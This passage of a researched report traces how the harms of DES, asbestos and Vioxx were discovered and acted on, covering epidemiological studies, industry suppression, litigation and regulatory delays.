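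White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, compared women born between 1947 and 1971 with women born earlier. The younger generation had 3.2 times the expected number of cases at ages 45–49 and 1.8 times at ages 60–64, but no excess at 55–59. The confidence intervals were wide. The researchers knew the women's birth years but not which of them had been exposed to DES. Most had not been, so the comparison probably understates the drug's effect. Boekel and colleagues, who studied women known to have been exposed, found that vaginal cancer of all kinds was 8.3 times as common as expected at ages 60–69, although the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 29.9. The absolute risk is still small. The Netherlands Cancer Institute's *No increased risk of breast cancer found in DES daughters* quotes Boekel as expecting at most one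 case before age 65 among 1,000 exposed women aged 50.

Other harms turned out to be far more common than the cancer. These are some of the cumulative risks from Hoover and colleagues' study.

| Harm to daughters | Exposed | Unexposed | Extra cases per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% | 178 |
| Premature delivery, among women who gave birth | 53.3% | 17.8% | about 355 |
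| Ectopic pregnancy, among women who had been pregnant | 14.6% | 2.9% | 117 |
| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | almost none | about 1 |

Infertility and premature birth have many causes, and in 1971 many of the daughters were still too young to have tried to conceive. Without the cancer, a doctor treating one of them for infertility ten years later would have had little reason to ask what her mother had taken. The cancer gave researchers a reason to find exposed daughters and follow them. The Chicago trial's records showed which mothers had received DES, so from 1975 researchers were able to trace and examine 338 exposed and 298 unexposed daughters.

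Exposed sons have higher rates of undescended testicles and some other genital abnormalities. *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* found no clear increase in cancer among the exposed daughters' children, but those children are still relatively young.

### Suing an unknown manufacturer

A daughter who could prove that DES caused her cancer might still not know which company to sue, because about 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula and pharmacists often used whichever brand they had in stock. Courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant's own product caused the injury, and most of the early DES claims that reached judgment failed because the claimant could not show this.

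In March 1980, the California Supreme Court changed the rule by four votes to three in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980). Mosk's majority opinion began with a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them had hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which hunter had hit him, so the court held both liable unless one could clear himself. Both hunters had been in court, but Judith Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and the company that made her mother's tablets might not have been among them. Mosk also rejected her claim that the companies had acted together, because firms in every industry rely on each other's tests and methods.

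The majority adopted market-share liability instead. A claimant had to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES used to prevent miscarriage. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share, unless it could prove that it had not made the tablets the claimant's mother took. A company with 30% of sales would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

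The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay for an injury it had probably not caused. That is true in any single case, since there is a 90% chance that a company with 10% of sales did not make the drug a particular claimant's mother took. But among 1,000 claimants, the company would have supplied the mothers of about 100, and paying a tenth of every award would cost it about as much as paying those 100 in full. The dissenters also objected that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share, and in a later case the court had to consider whether 10% of national sales was enough.

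Market-share liability helps a claimant who can show that DES injured her but not which company made it. A woman with breast cancer would face a harder problem, because even if the original bottle identified the manufacturer, she could not show that her cancer was one of the extra cases caused by DES.

### The four dates

In November 1971, the FDA told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. The drug remained on sale for other purposes, and in 1975 the agency approved it as an emergency contraceptive. French doctors kept prescribing it in pregnancy until 1977, according to *Consequences of in utero diethylstilbestrol (DES) exposure*.

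| Date | Failure to prevent miscarriage | Cancer in daughters |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Early 1950s, as trials began to find no benefit | Late 1960s or 1970, when a Boston family mentioned DES |
| Sufficient evidence | 1953, from the Chicago trial | By early 1971, when Herbst and colleagues had interviewed the mothers |
| Public proof | 1953, though many doctors did not accept it | April to August 1971, from the first study to its confirmation |
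| Withdrawal or restriction | November 1971, and then because of the cancer | November 1971 in the United States, 1977 in France |

The first warning of cancer may have come earlier. Sindell alleged that while the companies were still selling DES for use in pregnancy, they knew or should have known that it could cause cancer, but the court did not have to decide whether that was true.

The FDA first authorised DES for preventing miscarriage in 1947, so the discovery lag for that use was 24 years. Most of the lag was onset delay, because the first patients were born around 1950 and reached the typical age for the cancer in the late 1960s. Better surveillance could have brought the discovery forward by only a few years. Although nobody yet knew about the cancer when the Chicago trial found that DES did not work, stopping its use in pregnancy then would have protected the daughters who were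 exposed over the next 18 years.

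## Asbestos: early warnings, three diseases and decades of delay

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, fireproof fibres. The main commercial kinds are white (chrysotile), blue (crocidolite) and brown (amosite). Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In a history of the research, Garfinkel puts American production at about 6,000 tons in 1900 and 650,000 in 1975.

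DES seemed harmless until the daughters of women who took it grew up, but within 20 years of the first asbestos mine opening, people had noticed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that leaves patients short of breath. The links between asbestos and two other diseases, lung cancer and mesothelioma, took much longer to discover, and each has a separate history.

### Asbestosis

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. Gee and Greenberg note that her report and two similar ones by women inspectors, in 1909 and 1910, appeared in annual volumes that circulated widely among politicians and officials. Nobody refuted the reports or acted on them.

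In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive, but nobody checked whether the other nine had died. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

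In 1930 the medical inspector Merewether and the factory inspector Price published the first proper count of asbestosis, a study of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of them had the disease, and the rate rose from zero among those employed for less than four years to 66% among those employed for at least 20. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out people who had become too ill to work. Britain introduced dust controls and compensation the following year, but the rules covered only part of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

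Other investigators overlooked how much the length of employment mattered. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes a wartime study of four American naval shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes. The investigators concluded that the work was safe below a certain dust level. Most of the workers had been exposed for less than five years, so they would have had little asbestosis even if the work was dangerous.

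### Lung cancer

From the 1930s, doctors reported lung cancer in people who had asbestosis. Germany was the first to act on these reports, making the combination of the two diseases eligible for compensation in 1943, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019). In 1949 Merewether reported that post-mortems had found lung cancer in 31 of 235 people with asbestosis (13.2%), but in only 91 of 6,884 (1.3%) with silicosis, a similar scarring caused by silica dust. Sceptics objected that pathologists are more likely to examine unusual cases. That might raise both percentages, but it would not easily explain a tenfold difference between them.

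In 1953 Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory in Rochdale in northern England, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. Doll followed 113 men who had spent at least 20 years in the dusty parts of the factory, and compared their deaths with the number expected from national rates. Thirty-nine had died, when 15.4 deaths were expected. Eleven had died of lung cancer, when 0.8 were expected, and all 11 also had asbestosis. If asbestos had no effect, the probability of 11 or more lung cancer deaths would be about one in a billion. Doll published the results in 1955.

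Some specialists still thought the link between asbestos and cancer was unproved, partly because studies often lacked information about smoking. Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) answered them in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* by tracing all 632 men who belonged to two branches of the insulation workers' union in and around New York at the end of 1942. Starting from old membership lists gave them 20 years of follow-up, to the end of 1962, without having to wait for it. They counted each man's years only once 20 years had passed since his first exposure. Forty-five of the men had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 expected, a relative risk of 6.8.

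Selikoff and his colleagues did not know how much the dead men had smoked, so they calculated how much of the excess lung cancer smoking could explain at most. If every man had smoked at least a pack a day, the group's lung cancer rate would have been only about 3.4 times the national rate, because the national figure already included many smokers. The observed rate was twice that. Interviews with 320 of the 377 survivors showed that a substantial minority had never smoked cigarettes regularly.

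Smoking made the effect of asbestos on lung cancer harder to see, partly because it was raising the background rate while researchers were looking for the link. In the death rates that Selikoff and colleagues used, lung cancer killed 7 in 10,000 white American men aged 60–64 each year in the mid-1940s and 17 in 10,000 around 1960. Klebe and colleagues also report that lung cancers in people exposed to asbestos look the same as others on X-rays and under the microscope, so an individual tumour doesn't reveal its cause.

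Asbestos and smoking also reinforce each other. In a 1979 study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and both together by more than 50. On those figures, about 40 of every 50 lung cancers among smokers who worked with asbestos would not have occurred without the asbestos, but a doctor could attribute all 50 to smoking. The strength of this interaction is still debated. Klebe and colleagues cite a later study of insulation workers in which smoking and asbestos together multiplied the risk by about 14 in men without asbestosis and 37 in men with it.

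Doctors might also have no reason to ask about asbestos. Owen (1951), in *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung*, describes a ship's steward who became ill at 39. He had worked in a London asbestos factory for 12 months and later run a greengrocer's shop for 15 years before becoming a steward. His doctors asked about his earlier work only after they found traces of asbestos in material from his airways.

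### Mesothelioma

Mesothelioma is a disease characteristic of asbestos exposure. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) revealed the cause with just 33 patients from South Africa. Sleggs had become worried by the number of cases he was seeing in the Northern Cape, which had large blue asbestos mines. Apart from this series, pathologists had found no such tumour among 10,000 lungs examined in Johannesburg over five years.

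All but one of the 33 patients had probably been exposed to asbestos, usually 20 to 40 years or more earlier. The connection to the mines was not obvious at first, because the patients included housewives, farmers, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, none of whom was working in an asbestos mine. The researchers then asked where each person had lived and worked since birth. The accountant, whose cancer was diagnosed when he was 35, had lived near an asbestos mill and played on its waste dumps before leaving the mining district at the age of seven.

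Wagner and colleagues had no control group, and something else in the district could have caused the tumours. But four of the patients had been exposed to asbestos in industrial jobs and, as far as anyone could establish, had never been near the mines. Two had insulated locomotive boilers, one had insulated steam pipes and one had made fireproof clothing.

In *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) started with 83 mesothelioma patients from the London Hospital and obtained full histories for 76. They matched those patients by age and sex with a comparison group of 76 people in hospital for other diseases.

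| | Mesothelioma patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with asbestos, or lived with someone who did | 40 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Among the rest, lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory | 11 of 36 | 5 of 67 |

The odds ratios are about 8.3 for the first row and 5.5 for the second. The interviewers knew which patients had mesothelioma, which could have biased the answers. But they could question the comparison patients directly, while for nearly all the mesothelioma patients they had to rely on relatives, who might not know of an early job. One widow did not know that her husband had worked in an asbestos factory for two months before they married, but the researchers found his name in the factory's files. Other mesothelioma patients had never worked with asbestos, including women who had washed their husbands' overalls.

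The time from first exposure to death ranged from 16 to 55 years and averaged 37.5. Gee and Greenberg put the usual delay before onset at about 40 years for mesothelioma and 20 to 25 for lung cancer. Mesothelioma was already occurring decades before 1960. The earliest patient in Newhouse and Thompson's series died in 1917, and nine more died before 1950.

### Why short studies were reassuring

In 1967 Selikoff's group began following all 17,800 members of the insulation workers' union in the United States and Canada. *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers* (Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, 1980) reported members' deaths over the next ten years, grouped by the time since each man's first exposure.

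| Years since first exposure | Lung cancer deaths expected | Lung cancer deaths observed | Mesothelioma deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–19 | 11.2 | 36 | 5 |
| 20–29 | 38.0 | 164 | 41 |
| 30–39 | 29.9 | 177 | 66 |
| 40 or more | 25.9 | 109 | 63 |

If the researchers had looked only at the first 15 years after exposure, they would have had more than 55,000 person-years of observation but only seven deaths from lung cancer, compared with 3.4 expected, and none from mesothelioma. A study a tenth of the size would probably have found one lung cancer death or none. After 20 years there were 450 deaths from lung cancer and 170 from mesothelioma.

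Studying more workers would not solve this problem if they were all new to the trade. When the study began, 12,683 of the 17,800 men had started the work less than 20 years earlier. Combining everyone would have diluted the high risk of the older workers with the low risk of the rest.

Two other things made asbestos look safer in short studies than it was. People in physically demanding jobs tend to be healthier than average when a study begins, because sick people have already left. In the 1964 study, only 28 men died in the first five years, compared with 39.7 expected, although the excess of lung cancer was already visible. Death certificates also missed many cases. After reviewing medical records and tissue, Selikoff and colleagues attributed 175 deaths to mesothelioma and 168 to asbestosis, compared with 104 and 78 on the death certificates.

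### The latency lacuna

Asbestos factories became less dusty over the years, so any finding about workers' health could be dismissed as reflecting past conditions. Gee and Greenberg coined the term "latency lacuna" for the period when a changed product cannot yet be judged because its harms have not had time to appear. The Rochdale factory is one example.

The dust controls of 1931 took effect by 1933. When Doll published his study in 1955, the men with the highest risk had worked for years in the older, dustier conditions, and the risk was lower for those who had spent less time in them. That was consistent with the new conditions being safe. But lung cancer usually takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and a man who had started in 1933 had worked for only 22 years, so his good health was very little evidence that the new conditions were safe.

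Doll and the company updated the study in the mid-1960s. They wrote that the dangers had possibly been "completely eliminated", but that nobody could yet say so with confidence. By 1961 only 198 men had worked in the factory for 20 years or more. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, observes that the company preferred the suggestion that the dangers were gone to the caveat that followed it.

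In the 1970s Doll and the statistician Julian Peto found excess lung cancer among workers first exposed after 1933. By then stricter rules had come into force, and the company argued that past dust levels had been very high, which made current conditions look safe by comparison. Testing whether they were safe would take another 20 to 40 years. The same problem can arise whenever a product changes faster than its harms appear, as AI models may.

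Cleaner air reduced the danger, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of cases under the new conditions as evidence that the danger had gone. Murray had made the same mistake at the 1906 inquiry.

### Neglect and suppression

Before 1930 the main problem was neglect. The inspectors' warnings were public, but nobody surveyed workers' health and deaths, although it was possible to do so. By 1918 some insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that the work was harmful. Britain's Factory Department investigated in 1912 and 1917 but found too little evidence to justify further action. It needed more evidence than the insurers, who could turn away customers on a suspicion, because it had to justify imposing costs on an industry.

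After 1950 some companies obstructed research. Turner Brothers' directors tried to stop Doll's 1955 paper, but he published it anyway. Tweedale, a critic of the company who worked from its archive, writes that the attempt began to come to light only about 30 years later. Doll had also added passages to his drafts suggesting that the hazard had been eliminated, and some have suspected that the company pressured him to do so. Selikoff could not get access to an asbestos manufacturer's records, so he turned to the unions. In 1965 the medical officer at Turner & Newall, the parent company, resigned because he was appalled by the dust and the company would not let him publish cases of mesothelioma.

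The attempt to stop Doll probably caused little delay, because it failed. The companies' control over data may have mattered more. In the 1970s Doll and Peto agreed not to publish results on the Rochdale workers without the company's approval. The company pressed Peto to change his 1978 paper. He accepted some of the changes but kept his argument that white asbestos could cause mesothelioma.

Honest misjudgement caused some of the delay. In 1998 Doll told Tweedale that in the 1950s and 1960s nobody thought the cancer risk stayed proportional to the dose down to trivial levels, and that the warnings had not seemed too weak at the time.

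### The industry's defences

Companies often pointed to healthy old workers as evidence that asbestos was safe. In 1952 the Turner Brothers doctor visited Canadian mines and reported that many men over 70 were still active there. Gee and Greenberg call this reasoning the "pensioners' party fallacy", because a party for pensioners includes only the workers who survived. Deane had already explained the error in 1898.

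Another defence was that only blue asbestos caused mesothelioma. When the disease first attracted publicity, the Rochdale company blamed blue asbestos and denied using it. After mesotheliomas appeared among its own workers, who handled mostly white asbestos, the company began to find evidence that it had used some blue. In 1986 the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that all three kinds cause cancer. The defence had some basis, since many researchers consider white asbestos less dangerous than the others, though how much less is still disputed.

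Asbestos made brakes more reliable and buildings safer in a fire, and the industry's supporters also argued that it saved lives. In 1967 *The Lancet* called it "often irreplaceable". But many American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s.

The last main defence was that people could use asbestos safely under controlled conditions. Canada, a major producer, challenged France's 1997 ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. In 2001 the appeal body found that nobody had shown that controlled use worked, and that workers would still face a significant risk.

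### Bans and old buildings

Public proof did not immediately reduce production. *The Association between the Histological Subtypes of Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* notes that South African output peaked in 1977, 17 years after Wagner's paper. Britain's ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999.

Bans stop new sales but leave asbestos in walls, ceilings and pipes, where anyone who drills or saws into it can release the fibres. Researchers underestimated this danger because they had mostly studied factories. Even in Newhouse and Thompson's series, only 10 of the 31 patients exposed at work had held jobs covered by the 1931 rules. In 1981 Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of mesothelioma after working as a telephone engineer, helped profile 27 patients in London, none of whom reported having worked for an asbestos manufacturer. But in 1985 Doll and Peto estimated that indirect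 exposure in buildings caused no more than one death a year nationwide.

Ten years later Peto and his colleagues found that a quarter of the mesothelioma deaths they studied were from building and maintenance work. They projected that mesothelioma deaths among British men would keep rising until about 2020, to around 3,000 a year. Peto agreed that concentrating on factories had been a mistake, but said this was clear only in hindsight. Trade unionists replied that they and Selikoff had been warning about the risk to other workers for decades.

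In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency banned asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991. In 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of white asbestos. Chemical companies' trade associations challenged the new rule as too strict, while a union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had shown standing, the legal right to bring the case (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). The court therefore did not decide whether the rule was sound. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that asbestos already in place remains unregulated.

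### The four dates

| Date | Asbestosis | Lung cancer | Mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898, from Deane | 1930s, from case reports | 1940s and 1950s, from isolated cases |
| Sufficient evidence | Debatable, between 1906 and 1930 | Arguably 1943, when Germany began compensation, and 1955 at the latest | 1960, from Wagner and colleagues |
| Public proof | 1930, from Merewether and Price | 1955 to 1964, from Doll to Selikoff | 1960 to 1965, from Wagner to Newhouse and Thompson |
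| Withdrawal or restriction | 1931, through Britain's partial dust controls | 1999 in Britain, 2024 for the remaining uses of white asbestos in the United States | Blue asbestos withdrawn by British industry before 1979, then the same bans as for lung cancer |

Measured from the opening of the first Canadian mine in 1879, the discovery lag was 51 years for asbestosis and more than 75 for each of the cancers. Onset delay accounts for roughly half of the lag for mesothelioma and less for the other two diseases. The response delay also led to a great deal of avoidable disease. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of asbestos disease expected in the country between 1969 and 2030.

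## Vioxx: extra heart attacks hidden among ordinary ones

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. More than 80 million patients took it, according to *Author's Reply* (Kravitz, 2006). Unlike mesothelioma, heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so the evidence against Vioxx had to come from comparing large groups of patients. Specialists disagreed for years about what those comparisons meant.

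### A painkiller that spared the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two forms of an enzyme called cyclooxygenase (COX). COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and makes blood platelets clump together, while COX-2 drives pain and inflammation. Drugs that block both can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that these complications killed 16,500 Americans a year.

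Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 but has little effect on COX-1, so it was expected to relieve pain as well as older painkillers while causing fewer ulcers. Merck marketed it as a safer alternative and advertised it on television. Sales reached $2 billion a year, according to HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events May Have Been Identified Years Earlier*.

A drug that blocks only COX-2 could also endanger the heart by tipping the balance towards clots. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, while COX-2 is the main source of prostacyclin, which counteracts it. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that concerns about the heart arose in the late 1990s, while Merck was still developing Vioxx.

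### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

In 1999, researchers in 22 countries began a trial called VIGOR to test whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. They randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to either naproxen or 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, the two drugs relieved arthritis equally well. Ulcers, bleeding and similar problems affected 121 patients on naproxen and 56 on rofecoxib.

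Heart attacks, by contrast, were more common on rofecoxib. Bombardier and colleagues reported them in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, and described this as a lower rate on naproxen. The full count, made public in 2001, was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, a relative risk of 5.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible for the difference. Suppose rofecoxib multiplies the risk of a heart attack by R and naproxen multiplies it by N. The trial measured only R divided by N, which was about 5. If naproxen has no effect on the heart (N = 1), rofecoxib multiplies the risk by five. If rofecoxib has no effect (R = 1), N is 0.2, so naproxen prevents four heart attacks in five. Rofecoxib could also have multiplied the risk by 2.5 while naproxen halved it. Comparing rofecoxib with a placebo would have measured R directly,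 but it would have left people with a painful disease on dummy tablets for months.

Naproxen could plausibly have protected the heart, because it blocks COX-1 and so stops platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does. But nobody had tested this in a large placebo-controlled trial, and preventing 80% of heart attacks would have been a remarkable effect for an ordinary painkiller.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) compared its results with those of people who took a placebo in trials of heart-attack prevention. Patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74% a year, compared with 0.52% for those on placebo. They concluded that the data raised "a cautionary flag" and called for more trials. The comparison was weak evidence, since people with rheumatoid arthritis may differ in many ways from the volunteers in prevention trials. The rate on naproxen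 was only 0.15% a year, so taken literally, the comparison implied that rofecoxib was somewhat harmful and naproxen highly protective.

The FDA had received the VIGOR results in June 2000. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* dates the resulting label warning to April 2002, nearly two years later.

### Adding up the trials

There was also evidence beyond VIGOR. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Jüni, Nartey and colleagues combined 18 randomised trials of rofecoxib in people with arthritis or back pain, all sponsored by Merck. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the overall risk each time. This shows what an analyst could have known at each date.

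Before VIGOR, the trials contained 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, and showed no sign of extra risk. VIGOR brought the total to 40 heart attacks. By the end of 2000 there were 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). If rofecoxib were harmless, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 100. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

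Almost half of those 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the total is ambiguous in the same way as VIGOR's results. The results look less decisive when the trials are grouped by what the comparison patients took.

| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of a heart attack | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
| Painkillers other than naproxen | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
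| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |

A defender of Vioxx could point out that we would expect this pattern if naproxen protected the heart and rofecoxib did nothing. Jüni and colleagues replied that the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). That is true, but with so few heart attacks the test had little power to detect a real difference. The placebo comparison is consistent with anything from a large reduction in risk to a threefold increase. Most of the placebo trials lasted only weeks. At the comparison groups' typical rate of 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, six six-week trials of 1,000 people each would produce about one heart attack in total.

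Jüni and colleagues therefore also tested the naproxen explanation. They combined 11 observational studies and found that people taking naproxen had 0.86 times the usual risk of a heart attack (interval 0.75 to 0.99). If that is right, rofecoxib must have multiplied the risk in VIGOR by about 4.3 instead of 5. Observational studies can be confounded, but naproxen could explain the VIGOR result only if confounding had hidden an enormous benefit. The studies that Merck funded found more protection than the others did.

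Merck's researchers had done their own pooled analyses and found either no increase in risk or an increase only in comparison with naproxen. This may be partly because they counted heart attacks together with strokes and certain deaths. In Jüni and colleagues' data, rofecoxib more than doubled the risk of heart attack but had no visible effect on strokes (relative risk 1.02). Combining the outcomes reduced the relative risk to 1.55.

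### The placebo trials that nobody had pooled

Five years later, Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. Lawsuits had given them access to Merck's data on individual patients, including data from six unpublished trials. According to MDedge, those six included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before the decisive 2004 study. The researchers pooled 30 trials with 20,152 participants and counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots.

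| Data available by | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Ross and colleagues, all of whom were or had been paid consultants to people suing Merck, concluded that the risk was detectable by June 2001. Merck said their analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". The result for June 2001 also only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and testing growing data repeatedly raises the chance of at least one false alarm. That makes it easier to dismiss than the later figures.

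Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the combined trials had shown no difference between Vioxx and placebo until the last trial, according to HCPLive. He was referring to heart events that an expert committee had confirmed, while Ross and colleagues counted those that the trial doctors reported. The broader count includes more mistakes, but it also includes more events to analyze.

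It takes more evidence to prove that a drug is harmful than to justify avoiding it. Merck said it withdrew Vioxx because the data raised questions and other treatments were available. Jüni and colleagues argued that both reasons had applied since 2000. Patients at high risk of bleeding ulcers had more to lose from a withdrawal, but Merck could have restricted the drug to them.

### APPROVe and the 18-month defence

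Evidence from the APPROVe trial ended the dispute over naproxen, although the trial was designed to test whether rofecoxib could stop polyps from growing back in the bowel. Its participants were not expected to need long-term painkillers, so the researchers could give half of them a placebo for three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Of the 1,287 people who took 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, 46 had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, compared with 26 of the 1,299 who took the placebo (relative risk 1.92, confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial's safety board recommended stopping about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug.

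Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. Merck relied on this claim in court because it implied that short courses of Vioxx were safe. It would also help explain the late discovery, since shorter trials could not have revealed a harm that took 18 months to begin.

| Period | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | Rate on rofecoxib, per 100 people a year | Rate on placebo, per 100 people a year | Relative risk |
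|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | 22 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Second 18 months | 24 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 |

The rate on rofecoxib rose only slightly in the second half. Most of the change in relative risk came from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two-thirds. If that rate had stayed at 1.13, the later relative risk would have been about 1.5. Six events are too few to show whether the fall was due to chance. The confidence interval for the first 18 months, from 0.64 to 2.15, also includes a doubling of the risk.

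In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the paper. The researchers had tested whether the relative risk changed over time, but the analysts had measured time on a different scale from the one specified. Errors and Omissions' *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces the correction, which changed the test's p-value from 0.01 to 0.07 and removed the statements about 18 months. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) attributes the error to Merck. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe.

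The original analysis also left out events that occurred more than two weeks after a participant stopped taking the tablets. More people stopped taking rofecoxib than placebo, often because of high blood pressure or other side effects. HealthDay's *Journal corrects Vioxx article to reflect short term heart risk* reports that including the later events suggested a difference between the groups from about four months, although the difference was not statistically significant. Merck stood by the original results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co stands by Vioxx article after corrected analysis*.

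The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (Baron and colleagues, 2008), followed most participants for at least a year after treatment. It counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio between the groups did not change substantially over time. The researchers said the data were compatible with an early increase in risk but cautioned, in a passage quoted in MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk began.

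Other evidence suggests the extra risk began early. In Jüni and colleagues' analysis, the relative risk of heart attack was 2.33 in trials shorter than six months and 2.17 in longer ones, though the confidence interval for the shorter trials included 1.0. The 18-month delay is therefore unproven and looks unlikely, but APPROVe alone cannot rule it out.

### Why doctors could not have noticed

A doctor might have 100 patients who each take Vioxx for a year and whose normal risk of a heart attack during that year is one in 100. The doctor should expect one heart attack if the drug is harmless and two if it doubles the risk. But there is about a 25% chance of two or more heart attacks if the drug is harmless, and a 40% chance of one or none if it doubles the risk. Three malformed babies were enough to alert McBride to thalidomide, but three heart attacks among elderly patients would have seemed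 normal.

Many patients also had other conditions that could explain a heart attack. Jüni and colleagues cite a study of Tennessee's public health insurance programme in which more than 40% of rofecoxib users had a history of cardiovascular disease. A doctor whose patient had smoked or had high blood pressure would have had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

This limited voluntary reporting schemes too. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) note in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* that such schemes are poor at detecting common events, but think British health records could have revealed the risk within two years.

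The trials made the harm look rarer than it was in ordinary use, because they mostly excluded people with heart disease. The Tennessee patients had heart attacks eight times as often as the trials' comparison groups. If rofecoxib multiplied the risk by 2.24 in both populations, it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 like the Tennessee patients.

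### How many people did it injure?

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, studied the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan with more than six million members. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham, Campen and colleagues identified 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths among 1.4 million people who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers. They matched each case with up to four other users of the same age and sex. Current use of rofecoxib was associated with 1.59 times the odds of these events compared with celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). At doses above 25 milligrams, the odds were 3.58 times as high, although only ten of the cases involved doses that high. Naproxen showed no protective effect.

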